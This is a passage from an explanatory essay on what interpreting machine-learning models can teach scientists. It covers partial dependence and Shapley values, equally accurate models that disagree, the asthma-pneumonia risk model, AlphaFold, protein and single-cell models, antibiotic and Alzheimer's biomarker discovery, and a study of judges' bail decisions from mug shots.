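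The difference between the plots grows as features become more dependent on one another. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) tests explanations by using them to reconstruct a model's predictions. It concludes that how much an explanation can convey depends more on how far the inputs are from independent than on the method. For one model, the reconstruction from ordinary partial dependence was far worse than always guessing the model's average output. The paper excludes that model's data set from its pooled results because it dominated them, and acknowledges that this removes the clearest real case of the failure it warns about.

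Laura has few students at some grades, so she adds six copies of her data in which she raises or lowers each Portuguese grade by one, two or three points. She thinks this is realistic because students have good and bad days and teachers mark inconsistently. If she is wrong about how noisy grades are, the averages will be inaccurate.

Laura's plot shows maths grades rising steeply with Portuguese grades between about 8 and 17 and changing little outside that range. The flat ends of the curve may not be real, because the confidence intervals are wide both above 17 and below 8, where the network had very few students to learn from. They therefore do not establish that language skills stop mattering at the extremes. Laura can trust only the part of the curve between 8 and 17, where the intervals are narrow.

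The intervals have to cover two sources of error. Model error is the difference between the answer from Laura's network and that from a perfect one. Estimation error arises because she averages the network's predictions over a limited number of students. More student records, even ones without maths grades, could reduce the estimation error but would not correct a mistake in the network. Most of the uncertainty in her plot comes from model error.

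To measure model error, Laura can train networks on different samples of students and see how much the networks' curves differ. This only reveals errors that vary between networks. If maths grades jumped sharply at the pass mark and every network smoothed out the jump, the curves would agree closely and all be wrong. The intervals therefore require the assumption that the training procedure is unbiased, meaning that the average of the networks from all possible training samples would be the perfect network. Nobody can test this without the perfect network for comparison. The intervals may also be somewhat too narrow, because Laura has to reuse the same students instead of drawing new samples.

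Laura may not need the network for this question, since she could average the real maths grades of the students in each group. Freiesleben and colleagues advise against using a model when there is a more reliable way to calculate the answer. The method is more useful when features are easy to record but outcomes are hard to measure or lie in the future, as with students who have taken their Portuguese exam but not yet their maths exam. The network can then estimate the missing grades, as long as these students resemble the ones it was trained on.

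### Equally accurate models, different explanations

If two models predict equally well but rely on different features, the features one of them relies on can't simply be a fact about the world. Statisticians call the existence of such models the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) uses "multiplicity" for the differences in behaviour among equally good models, and notes that such models often give conflicting feature-importance scores.

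The simplest case is a data set that contains the same measurement twice, as x₁ and x₂. One model outputs x₁, another outputs x₂, and a third outputs their average. All three make the same prediction for every real person. When x₁ and x₂ are both 1, their interventional Shapley values are 1 and 0 in the first model, 0 and 1 in the second, and ½ and ½ in the third. The conditional values are ½ and ½ in all three, because they depend only on a model's outputs for data that can occur. That makes them better candidates for facts about the world, though the equal split is a convention of the method, since no data of this kind could show that one copy matters more than the other.

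*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2025) shows how this affects published biology. Bensmail trained 10,000 logistic regressions to tell tumours from normal tissue by gene activity. These models have one weight per gene and are easy to read. A penalty kept the weights small during training, and Bensmail tried 100 penalty strengths on each of 100 splits of the patients into training and test groups.

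The models were about 98.4% accurate on average, and those with the strongest and weakest penalties differed by only 0.21 percentage points. But they ranked different genes highest. HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes in 73 of the 100 divisions for strongly penalised models and in none for weakly penalised ones. For CCK, the figures were 2 and 87. These differences were systematic, since the same genes kept appearing with the same kind of penalty.

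Biologists often deal with unstable rankings by averaging them over many models. Bensmail simulated researchers who tried a range of penalties, averaged the results and reported the top 50 genes. A typical list shared 41 genes with one of the fitted models, but which model depended on where the researcher had centred the range. HMGCS2 appeared in none of 50 simulated reports that used a conventional range. In 43 of those reports, the list combined genes from both ends of the range more fully than any single model did, so nobody had tested a model that relied on that combination.

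Averaging worked even less well when Bensmail reconstructed a published method for finding biomarkers and repeated it on 20 resamples of the patients. The model closest to the averaged list contained only 23 of its 50 genes, and no gene appeared in all 20 models.

The models in the main experiment were fully legible, so better interpretability methods would not have helped. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a network describes "one arbitrary member" of a set of equally good models.

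Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, distinguish three things that an importance score can describe: a single fitted model, a learning procedure that would produce somewhat different models from different samples, or the best possible predictor, which depends only on the phenomenon. HMGCS2's high rank is a fact about logistic regressions with strong penalties. To learn about the best possible predictor, Burk and colleagues recommend searching over many kinds of model and settings, or combining the best ones. They admit that in practice this looks much like studying a learning procedure, but takes more computation.

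Other researchers report how much a feature's importance varies between models. Bensmail's review of this work includes a method by Fisher and colleagues (2019) that finds a feature's highest and lowest importance across all well-performing models. Laberge and colleagues (2023) keep only the statements about importance that hold for all such models. This is safer than an average, but it can leave few statements to report.

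*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) warns that two models with different importance scores don't necessarily work by different causal mechanisms. Agreement between explanations can also mislead, because every model may have learned the same pattern from the same unrepresentative data.

### What it means for a feature not to matter

A scientist who reads that a feature "doesn't matter" should ask in what sense. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, sort interpretability methods by what a score of zero is supposed to mean. Their main senses are:

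| A feature doesn't matter if… | What this is a fact about |
|---|---|
| changing it never changes the model's output | The model |
| models of a given kind could predict just as well without it | The phenomenon and the kind of model |
| it carries no information about the outcome on its own | The phenomenon |
| it adds no information to the other features | The phenomenon and the choice of features |
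| changing it in the world would not change the outcome | Causes in the phenomenon |

An input can affect an outcome without improving a model's prediction of it, depending on what other inputs the model has. Suppose a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is on, and people set the switches at random. Either switch alone carries no information about the lamp, but the two together determine it. Or suppose tutoring improves students' Portuguese, and better Portuguese is the only way tutoring helps them in maths. Once a student's Portuguese grade is known, tutoring adds no information about maths. A network given that grade could ignore tutoring and lose no accuracy, yet cancelling the tutoring would lower maths grades.

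A model can also score well without learning what the score is meant to measure. Biologists turn down genes one at a time in living cells and train models to predict how the other genes respond. The procedure itself disturbs a cell, whichever gene they choose. Raskutti and colleagues point out that a model can therefore learn only this general disturbance, make the same prediction for every gene, and still beat a baseline that predicts the cell will look like an undisturbed one. A better test is whether the model beats the best single prediction for all the disturbed cells.

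If researchers assign a feature at random, as in a drug trial, the feature affects the outcome exactly when it is associated with the outcome. Without random assignment, an association may come from a common cause. Freiesleben and colleagues say their own method can't solve this problem, since ordinary training data contain only associations. From such data, a researcher can learn that students who are good at Portuguese tend to be good at maths, but not whether tutoring in Portuguese would raise their maths grades.

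Shapley values can misstate a feature's effect in the world even when the model is perfect. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) applies them to the true salary formula in an invented example where age affects education, both affect seniority, and all three affect salary. The interventional value for education leaves out the extra pay people get because education made them more senior, since "interventional" here means changing the model's education input, not giving someone more education. The conditional value for seniority includes some of what education and age contribute.

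Scientists can draw causal conclusions from a model if they add knowledge from elsewhere. A partial dependence plot can show a causal effect, even though it may average over combinations of features that no real student has. The model must be accurate, and its other features must account for every common cause of the plotted feature and the outcome, without being effects of the plotted feature. Scientists need knowledge of schools to judge whether the features meet these conditions, because examining the network can't tell them.

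### Asthma and pneumonia

People can read a model correctly and still be misled, as in the pneumonia case that Sullivan discusses. It comes from a mid-1990s project that aimed to let hospitals admit patients at high risk of dying and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a separate program had produced a readable rule that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma.

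The pattern was in the data because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed that problem, but they decided against using the networks because they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns the networks might have learned.

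Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and used a model that people can read. It adds up a separate score for each feature and for a few pairs of features:

risk score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

Each f can be plotted as a graph or heat map, so a doctor can see exactly how much a patient's age adds to the score. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the other methods Caruana and colleagues tried on these data. The model assigns a lower risk of death to patients with asthma, and also to those with chest pain or chronic lung disease. The researchers suspect that the last two groups, like the asthma patients, got earlier or more aggressive care.

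Invented numbers show how this can happen:

| | Deaths with ordinary care | Deaths with intensive care | Share in intensive care | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 20% | 8% | 95% | 8.6% |
| No asthma | 10% | 5% | 10% | 9.5% |

Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous whether or not patients get intensive care, but patients with asthma die less often overall because nearly all of them get it. A model that leaves out the type of care will correctly predict a lower risk for them. If a hospital sent them home because of that prediction, their risk in this example would rise from 8.6% to at least 20%.

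The model's link between asthma and a lower risk of death is a fact about the world, since patients with asthma did die less often in those hospitals. The link could even be causal in a limited sense, because a record of asthma led doctors to give care that saved lives. But it isn't a fact about what asthma itself does to someone with pneumonia. In *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) says the same model is good for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under existing care, but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

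Other graphs in the model reflect how hospitals keep records. The recorded heart rate was 0 for 91% of the patients, meaning that staff hadn't measured it or had assumed it was normal. The data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, so the graph over that range doesn't show how risk varies with heart rate. The model also gave a lower risk to patients who hadn't been tested for blood urea nitrogen, a sign of kidney trouble, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy.

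Reading the model still helped the researchers notice these patterns and ask about them. Such a model's graphs rest on correlations and would change if someone retrained it with more or fewer features, but the researchers warn that it is tempting to read the model causally. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) similarly argues that, in physics, connecting a model's behaviour to causes requires information that is not in the model's structure.

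For asthma, that information is hard to get. The 46 features don't include intensive care, and adding it might not help much, since few patients with asthma went without it. Doctors could settle the matter by randomly denying some of them intensive care, but that would be unethical, as Caruana (2017) notes in *Transparent ML*. Caruana and colleagues suggest that experts remove the asthma graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The experts would have to use what they already know about asthma to decide how much to raise it, because they can't learn that from the model.

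## What has looking inside networks taught scientists about nature?

Doctors could see what the pneumonia model had learned about asthma, but they had to know how hospitals treat asthma to interpret it. Similarly, biologists who look inside a network may find out what its predictions depend on, but they need other evidence before they can say anything new about cells or molecules. In a few cases, researchers have gone on to collect that evidence.

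### AlphaFold and how proteins fold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Biologists spent decades trying to predict the shape from the sequence of amino acids. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a network from Google DeepMind, did far better than any earlier system at CASP, the field's biennial contest. It averaged 85.1 out of 100 on the hardest proteins. Average scores for such proteins had risen from 52.9 to 65.7 over the previous two contests.

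From this success alone, we can infer that a protein's sequence, together with the sequences of related proteins, usually contains enough information to work out its shape. The related proteins help because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as species evolve. A network could therefore work out shapes from these linked changes without learning the physics of folding. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that AlphaFold 2 does not explicitly derive structures from a compact theory of folding.

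Predicting a protein's final shape is a different problem from explaining how the chain folds into it. Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022), in *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, tested whether AlphaFold 2 and seven other programs provide any information about the folding process. All eight produce a series of intermediate structures before the final one, and the researchers compared these with the stages that real proteins go through. AlphaFold 2 does not normally output its intermediate structures, but DeepMind had trained extra modules to turn the activity at each stage of the network into a structure, and it supplied the results.

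The researchers had laboratory data on 170 proteins, of which 90 fold in a single step and 80 pause at one or more intermediate shapes. AlphaFold 2's drafts identified the right group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 66% for a rule that used only the length of the chain. For nine proteins, the researchers could also compare the drafts with experiments on the intermediate shapes. Seven of the nine scored about 0.1 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

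So the order in which AlphaFold 2 works out a structure is a poor guide to the order in which a protein folds. This is not very surprising, since DeepMind trained the network to predict structures accurately, not to imitate folding. The weights may still contain information about folding in some other form.

Mehta (2026), in *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, looked for such information by damaging the network in a controlled way. The main part of AlphaFold 2 has 48 blocks of layers. Mehta shrank the weights in the first few blocks, typically to three quarters of their size, and blurred them slightly by averaging each with its neighbours, then repeated this with more and more blocks. The predicted structure of ubiquitin, a small and much-studied protein, gradually unfolded. Its contacts, the places where distant parts of the chain touch,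 broke in the same order as when chemists unfold the real protein. Random changes of the same overall size only produced broken chains, so the order must depend on something in the trained weights.

That is an interesting result about the network, but nobody learned anything new about ubiquitin from it, because the evidence linking the network to the protein comes from decades of experiments that had already established the order. Mehta also chose settings that made the network unusually sensitive to damage, including a reduced set of related sequences. A better test would be to predict the order for a protein that nobody has measured, and then measure it.

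Mehta's results for other proteins show why that test is necessary. KaiB, part of the daily clock of some bacteria, switches between two shapes, but AlphaFold 2 predicts only one of them. Mehta damaged five separately trained versions of the network, and none produced the other shape. Anyone who took their agreement as a sign of truth would have wrongly concluded that KaiB has only one shape. For α-synuclein, a protein involved in Parkinson's disease that has no fixed shape, each version gave a different answer.

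*Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is more optimistic. It notes that simulating the physics of a protein with more than about 50 amino acids is still infeasible, while AlphaFold 2 predicts a structure in seconds or minutes with far fewer calculations. The paper therefore calls the network a "better-reduced" description of protein folding than our best physical theories, and expresses the hope that new mathematics will one day make that description readable. But AlphaFold 2 predicts only the protein's final shape, not how the chain folds into it, whereas Kepler's ellipse describes a planet's whole path.

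Biologists have learned about protein folding from AlphaFold 2's predictions without looking inside the network. The database of these predictions covers more than 214 million proteins, compared with about 200,000 structures from experiments. *FoldPAthreader* describes a program that searches the predictions for distant relatives of a protein and uses them to estimate its folding pathway. The results, which partly agree with experiments, suggest that the parts of a protein that evolution has preserved tend to form first. More agreement would be hard to show at present because experimenters have hardly any three-dimensional structures of proteins that are still folding, as *Unavailability of experimental 3D structural data on protein folding dynamics* explains.

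### Putting names to a protein model's features

Protein language models learn a good deal about protein structure and function from sequences alone, by filling in amino acids that researchers have hidden. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, used sparse autoencoders to find out what one such model, a small version of ESM-2, had learned. Each of the model's six layers has 320 neurons, and the autoencoders turned each layer's activity into 10,240 features.

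To name the features, Simon and Zou compared them with Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts have labelled parts of proteins, such as the site where an enzyme binds a metal. They used 433 kinds of label and scored every feature against every label:

- Precision is the share of the amino acids activating the feature that have the label.
- Recall is the share of the labelled regions in which the feature is active somewhere.
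- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Counting recall by region makes a big difference to a feature's score. One feature responds to just two positions in a type of enzyme region that is hundreds of amino acids long. It detected every such region in the test data and scored 1, but it would have scored 0.011 if recall had been measured as the share of labelled amino acids detected.

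A feature matched a label if its F1 was above 0.5 in two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. This threshold is fairly lenient, since a feature with a precision of 0.8 could miss 60% of the labelled regions and still pass, but the same threshold applied to single neurons. The best layer had 2,548 matching features, while no layer had more than 46 matching neurons. The features covered up to 143 kinds of label, compared with up to 15 for the neurons. The matches depend on what the model learned in training. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and trained new autoencoders, no features matched the biological labels, although hundreds responded to a particular amino acid.

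They also tested a few features by changing them. Collagen, the protein that holds skin and tendons together, has the amino acid glycine at every third position. Some features respond to this pattern. When the researchers turned up one of these features at a single glycine, the model became more likely to predict another glycine three positions later. Features that respond to glycine in general had no such effect.

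These findings are all about the model. The matched features show that ESM-2 had learned things biologists already knew, and the experts' labels connect those features to real proteins. New biology would have to come from elsewhere, such as the unmatched features, which make up more than 80% of the total.

So far the confirmed findings are modest, and they don't come from those features. One matched feature responds to a short pattern called a Nudix box. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. Simon and Zou looked up the exception in InterPro, another database, which listed a Nudix pattern there. The label was missing from Swiss-Prot, but the pattern was already known to biologists. Another feature suggested where some bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium. No database could confirm this, and Simon and Zou say it needs further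 work.

They asked a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to describe the unmatched features and then use the descriptions to predict how strongly new proteins would activate each feature. Over a sample of about 1,200 features, matched and unmatched, the typical correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72. Researchers have since done this on a much larger scale. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes a newer protein model for which GPT-5 wrote descriptions of all 16,384 features. Even a description that accurately predicts when a feature is active doesn't show whether the pattern matters to the protein.

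Confirming a mechanism takes laboratory experiments, so Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, present features that predict a protein's properties but have no known function as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* examines heat resistance in nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. The features that were associated with heat resistance corresponded to chemical bonds that biologists already knew to be stabilising, and also to some amino acids that nobody had studied in this role. An experimenter could swap those amino acids for others and measure whether the nanobody unfolds at a lower temperature.

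### Genes that are active together

Single-cell models learn from measurements of how active each gene is in millions of individual cells. Many biologists hoped to use them to learn which genes regulate others by switching them on or off. The models are transformers, so attention connects the genes to one another. Strong attention from one gene to another might mean that one regulates the other, or only that the two are usually active together, perhaps because a third gene controls both.

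Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested two of the best-known models, scGPT and Geneformer. The main test used experiments in which biologists had turned down one gene at a time and recorded which other genes changed. Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by Geneformer's attention, by their correlation with the turned-down gene, and by simple statistics. The table gives the AUC of each ranking for leukaemia cells (K562) and retinal cells (RPE1). The K562 figures come from somewhat different sets of experiments.

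| Ranking of the other genes | K562 cells | RPE1 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| How much each gene's activity varies between cells | 0.881 | 0.866 |

The last ranking is the same whichever gene the biologists turned down, so it contains no information about which genes regulate which. It presumably works because some genes are disturbed by almost anything. Kendiukhov combined simple statistics of this kind and reached 0.895 in K562 cells, and adding attention did not improve that score. In the retinal cells, attention was clearly better than correlation but still added nothing to the simple statistics.

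Attention did reflect real biology, including contacts between proteins in the early layers and known regulatory links in the later ones. Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads, the units that each compute their own pattern of attention, by how well they recovered known regulatory links, then switched off the top 50. The AUC barely moved, from 0.704 to 0.701. Switching off 20 random heads lowered it slightly more, to 0.697. The heads that best recover known regulatory links are apparently not the ones that matter for this task. Kendiukhov adds that the experiments are not a perfect test of regulation either, because turning down one gene may affect another only indirectly.

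The models' predictions have the same weakness. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven networks, including scGPT and Geneformer, with some deliberately crude methods. In one test, biologists had turned up 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The crude method for pairs was to add the two separate effects:

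activity after A and B = activity after A + activity after B − activity in untreated cells

Gene activities are expressed as logarithms. If turning up A raises a third gene's activity by 2 units and turning up B raises it by 1, the formula predicts that turning up both will raise it by 3. It can't represent any interaction between A and B, which is what biologists want to learn about. All seven networks had larger errors than this formula. When the researchers looked for interactions, none of the networks did better than predicting that the cells would not change at all.

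A simple linear method worked best for genes the models had not seen turned up or down. It used results from similar experiments on a different type of cell. Pretraining on millions of undisturbed cells gave only a small benefit. Data from such cells contain only associations between genes, so a model trained on them may have learned nothing about gene regulation for an interpretability method to find.

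*Systema* likewise found that simple averages did about as well as existing methods on ten data sets. But a 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, says that the models do better on some newer measures and that "the jury is still out" on their predictions. It looks much less likely that the models' attention reveals how genes control each other.

A small test supports the same conclusion for models that read DNA. *Can a DNA Language Model Tell You Where a Gene Starts?* (CAIRN Institute, October 2026) ran 1,500 pieces of DNA from five species through Evo 2 and used a sparse autoencoder to extract the model's features. The features separated plant DNA from animal DNA perfectly, but they predicted whether a gene's regulator switches it on or off only about as well as chance (AUC 0.506). That second result came from only 50 genes of each kind, so the test could have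 missed a weak signal.

### A new class of antibiotics

In the best-known success, the researchers tested their hypotheses in the laboratory. Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, used networks that represent a molecule as a set of atoms joined by bonds. They trained the networks on laboratory measurements to predict whether a compound would kill bacteria and whether it would poison human cells, then applied them to more than 12 million compounds, according to *‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics* (2023).

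For the most promising compounds, the researchers looked for what they call a rationale, a piece of the molecule that is enough by itself to get a high score for antibiotic activity. A search program finds it by removing atoms and bonds and checking the score each time. Compounds with the same rationale form a possible class of antibiotics.

The rationales are facts about the networks. To find out whether they also held for bacteria, Wong and colleagues tested 283 compounds on *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infections. The compounds that worked came disproportionately from the classes the rationales had suggested. One class killed bacteria that resist other antibiotics, including MRSA, a form of *S. aureus*, and it reduced skin and thigh infections in mice.

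None of this explained how the compounds kill bacteria. The Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates* describes the further laboratory work that did. Bacteria store energy by keeping more protons on one side of their membrane than on the other, and the new compounds seem to break down this difference. Wong called the evidence for this "pretty strong". The networks could not have supplied the explanation, because the researchers had trained them on which compounds kill bacteria, not on how they do it.

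It is less clear how much the rationales added. In 2020 the same laboratory had found another antibiotic candidate, halicin, mainly by testing compounds that a network scored highly, so predictions can be enough to find a candidate. The rationales provided a shared structure, which chemists can use to design and test related compounds. But a chemist could have sorted the highest-scoring compounds by structure without analysing the network. To know whether the rationales were better, someone would have to test the classes from both methods.

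### Alzheimer's disease and fragments of DNA

A case from 2026 depends more on what was inside the network. Dying cells release short pieces of DNA into the blood. The company Prima Mente trained a model called Pleiades on such pieces and on ordinary DNA. The training data included methyl groups, small chemical tags on DNA that help control genes. The company then trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease, using blood from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

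Goodfire, a company that makes interpretability tools, examined what the classifier relied on. Its researchers expected methyl groups, because earlier studies had linked them to Alzheimer's. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports that probes could read both methylation and fragment length from the model's last layer. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder and calculated how much each feature affected the diagnosis. But the nine features that accounted for most of the performance were all closely related to fragment length.

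Then, without using Pleiades, they calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, 2,478 numbers per person, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful. Many of these measured the share of unusually short fragments. A simple logistic regression on the 11 got an AUC of 0.78 on 25 people from a different study. A similar model using only methylation got 0.55, and one using only estimates of which cells the DNA came from got 0.54. A model with all three kinds of information got 0.84.

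Because the second study tested new people, its result is much better evidence than another look inside Pleiades would have been. If the link with length had come from a quirk in how the first study handled its blood samples, it would probably not have appeared in the second. The model also failed to detect Parkinson's disease, so it doesn't seem to be picking up brain disease in general.

But 25 people is a very small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the AUC of 0.78 runs from 0.56, barely better than guessing, to 0.95. The interval for methylation, 0.29 to 0.79, overlaps it, so the study doesn't establish that length is the better marker. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect the disease or something that happens to go with it, and that only experiments could show a biological mechanism. Yet the company's *Life Sciences* page calls this the "first major finding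 in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. That description seems premature while the evidence comes from the companies that made and studied the model. Larger tests are under way, and GEN, a biotechnology trade publication, reports that Prima Mente is also running studies that follow people over time.

Looking inside the model seems to have helped here. No one would have thought of fragment length from a list of diagnoses. Researchers could have found it in other ways, such as by trimming all the fragments to the same length and checking whether the classifier got worse, or by borrowing the idea from cancer research, where fragment length is already actively studied. But they would have needed a reason to investigate fragment length, and they had been expecting something else.

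### From a mechanism to a hypothesis

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, offer a general account of what such work can and can't establish. They propose five principles for working out how a network does something:

1. Treat the choice of what to study, such as single neurons, features or whole circuits, as a guess that may be wrong.
2. Check that the network uses a piece of information, and doesn't merely contain it.
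3. Find out what a part does, and not just that removing it has an effect.
4. Find out how the parts depend on one another.
5. Check which findings stay the same in other conditions or in other networks.

They add that every result depends partly on the method of measurement. Their example for the third principle comes from the zebra finch, a songbird. Suddenly silencing a certain region of its brain disrupts the bird's song immediately, but if researchers destroy the region permanently, the song eventually recovers. The sudden silencing also upsets other regions, so its effect is a poor guide to what the silenced region does. Similarly, when researchers switch off an attention head in a network, later parts sometimes make up for it.

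The principles sort the biological cases fairly well. Geneformer's regulatory heads are a clear example of the second, because they contain information about regulation that the prediction task hardly uses. Simon and Zou's glycine experiment goes further, because turning up the feature had the specific effect expected from its supposed role.

Following all five principles would still only produce knowledge of a network. Hu and colleagues treat a mechanism found in a model as, at first, only "a source of hypotheses" about the world. The network may do its task differently from nature, so someone has to test the hypothesis with new data, measurements or experiments, preferably without using the model. For example, five versions of AlphaFold 2 gave matching predictions for KaiB, which is the kind of stability sought under the fifth principle, but all five missed one of its shapes.

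The two cases that got as far as new data did not need a precise account of how the network got from its input to its answer, and neither group had one. Wong and colleagues knew which pieces of a molecule raised the score, and Goodfire knew that the diagnosis depended on fragment length. Any hypothesis needs testing, wherever it comes from. Hu and colleagues would argue, plausibly, that a precise account still helps because it leads to precise predictions, which are easier to test and can rule out more alternatives.

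This modest knowledge was enough because both groups could turn it into something to test without the network, a set of compounds and a set of blood measurements. Nobody has yet done this for most of ESM-2's unmatched features. To learn from one of them, a biologist first has to choose which amino acid to change and predict how that change should affect the protein if the feature means anything.

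## What can networks that predict people teach about minds and societies?

Scientists can use a network that predicts what people do as an instrument or as a theory. An instrument helps them find something they can then test without the network, as networks did with a new class of antibiotics. If they use the network as a theory, they are proposing that it works the way a mind or a brain does. How well they need to understand the network depends largely on how they use it.

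### Judges and mug shots

In the United States, a judge decides within a day or two of an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) looked for other influences on the decision. They used records of arrests between 2017 and 2020 in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where judges jailed about 23% of defendants.

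They built two models from 22,696 cases. One used the defendant's age, sex, criminal record and current charge. The other was a neural network that received only the mug shot, the photograph that the sheriff's office takes after an arrest. On 9,604 new cases, the two models together predicted the judge's decision with an AUC of 0.780, and the network alone reached 0.625. Since 0.5 is guessing, the face alone achieved this share of the possible improvement:

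(0.625 − 0.5) / (0.780 − 0.5) ≈ 45%

By another common measure, the share was 27%. Both figures describe what a photograph predicts by itself, not what it adds to the records. For example, a photograph usually shows the defendant's sex, which is already in the records.

Judges jailed defendants in the top quarter of the network's predictions 20.4 percentage points more often than those in the bottom quarter. The gap between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was only 4.8 points. Race, skin tone, age, sex, ratings of how trustworthy or dominant a face looked, and other people's guesses about whom the judge would jail together explained only 22% of the variation in the network's predictions. The predictions apparently also depended on features of the faces that nobody had identified.

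### Putting the difference into words

The researchers tried a saliency map on a network that estimates age, but it didn't help. It highlighted almost the whole face, because almost every part of a face changes with age. Saliency maps also don't show how a feature would have to change to alter the prediction.

Ludwig and Mullainathan instead altered faces to raise or lower the network's prediction. Changing the pixels directly would have produced pictures that no longer looked like faces, so they trained a second system to generate realistic mug shots. It has two competing parts. A generator G turns a list of numbers z into a picture, and a classifier tries to tell these pictures from real mug shots. Each improves by competing with the other. In outline, the researchers then changed z in many small steps:

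new z = z + s × ∇m(G(z))

Here m is the predicted chance of detention, ∇m is the direction in which changing z raises m fastest, and s is the step size. The generator produces every picture along the way, so each one still looks like a face. In one pair, the predicted chance of detention was 13% for one version of a face and 41% for the other.

The researchers might have seen whatever they expected in the pairs, so they asked 54 online participants to interpret them instead. Each participant saw 50 pairs, guessed which face in each pair had the higher prediction, and then learned the answer. At first the participants did little better than chance, but after 30 pairs they were right 67% of the time. When the researchers asked what the difference was, nearly 40% mentioned how well-groomed the person looked.

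Other participants then rated the real mug shots for grooming. The network predicted a lower chance of jail for well-groomed defendants, and judges did jail them less often. To find a second feature, the researchers trained a new network on pairs of jailed and released defendants who were equally well-groomed, so that grooming could not distinguish them. This time, 22% of the comments were about how wide or full the face was. Judges jailed people with fuller faces less often.

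An increase of one standard deviation in grooming was associated with a fall of 2.0 percentage points in the detention rate, and the same increase in fullness of face with a fall of 2.8 points. These effects are sizeable, but the two new features and all the known ones together explained only 27% of the variation in the network's predictions. Some of the rest may be error, and some may be features that nobody has named. Fullness of face also helped to predict judges' decisions after the researchers had accounted for the network's own prediction, so people had used the network to find a feature containing information that the network had missed.

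Fifteen people who worked for public defenders or a legal aid society seldom mentioned either feature. They were about as good as the network at guessing from photographs whom judges had jailed. Their guesses and the network's predictions together explained about as much of the judges' decisions as the sum of what each explained alone, so the people and the network must have relied on largely different things.

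None of this proves that grooming affects judges, since untidy defendants may differ in other ways that judges notice. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore asked ordinary people to act as judges and randomly varied how well-groomed and full the defendants' faces looked. The participants were more likely to jail defendants who looked less well-groomed or had thinner faces. A proper test would need real judges, and the researchers suggest, for instance, studying video hearings, where a court could vary the size of the screen showing the defendant.

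### Are the judges making a mistake?

The network predicts judges' decisions rather than defendants' behavior. Wu and Zhang trained their network to pick out criminals, also using only photographs of faces. But a face is a far more plausible cause of a judge's decision than of a crime, because judges see the defendant's face and can react to it.

They might still be using the face as a clue to risk. If so, faces that make jail much more likely should belong to people who are much more likely to be arrested again. Ludwig and Mullainathan estimated how large the difference would have to be:

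- When the network's prediction from the face is 10 percentage points higher, the detention rate is about 7.0 points higher.
- When a defendant's predicted risk of rearrest is 10 points higher, the detention rate is about 6.1 points higher.
- So if judges used faces only as a clue to risk, a 10-point difference in the network's prediction should go with a difference of about 7.0 / 0.61 = 11.4 points in rearrests.

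Among released defendants, the difference was only 6.1 points. Jailed defendants had no chance to be rearrested, so their figure is unknown. For the average over all defendants to reach 11.4, the unknown figure A would have to satisfy

0.767 × 6.1 + 0.233 × A = 11.4,

which makes A about 29 points, nearly five times the figure for released defendants. The researchers consider this implausible and tentatively conclude that judges are making a mistake.

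The calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that judges respond to risk they see in a face as strongly as to risk predicted by a statistical model. The 6.1 points are also hard to interpret, because they could mean that faces reveal something about risk, or that police officers react to faces much as judges do when deciding whom to arrest. The finding that judges' decisions are related to grooming and fullness of face doesn't depend on settling this.

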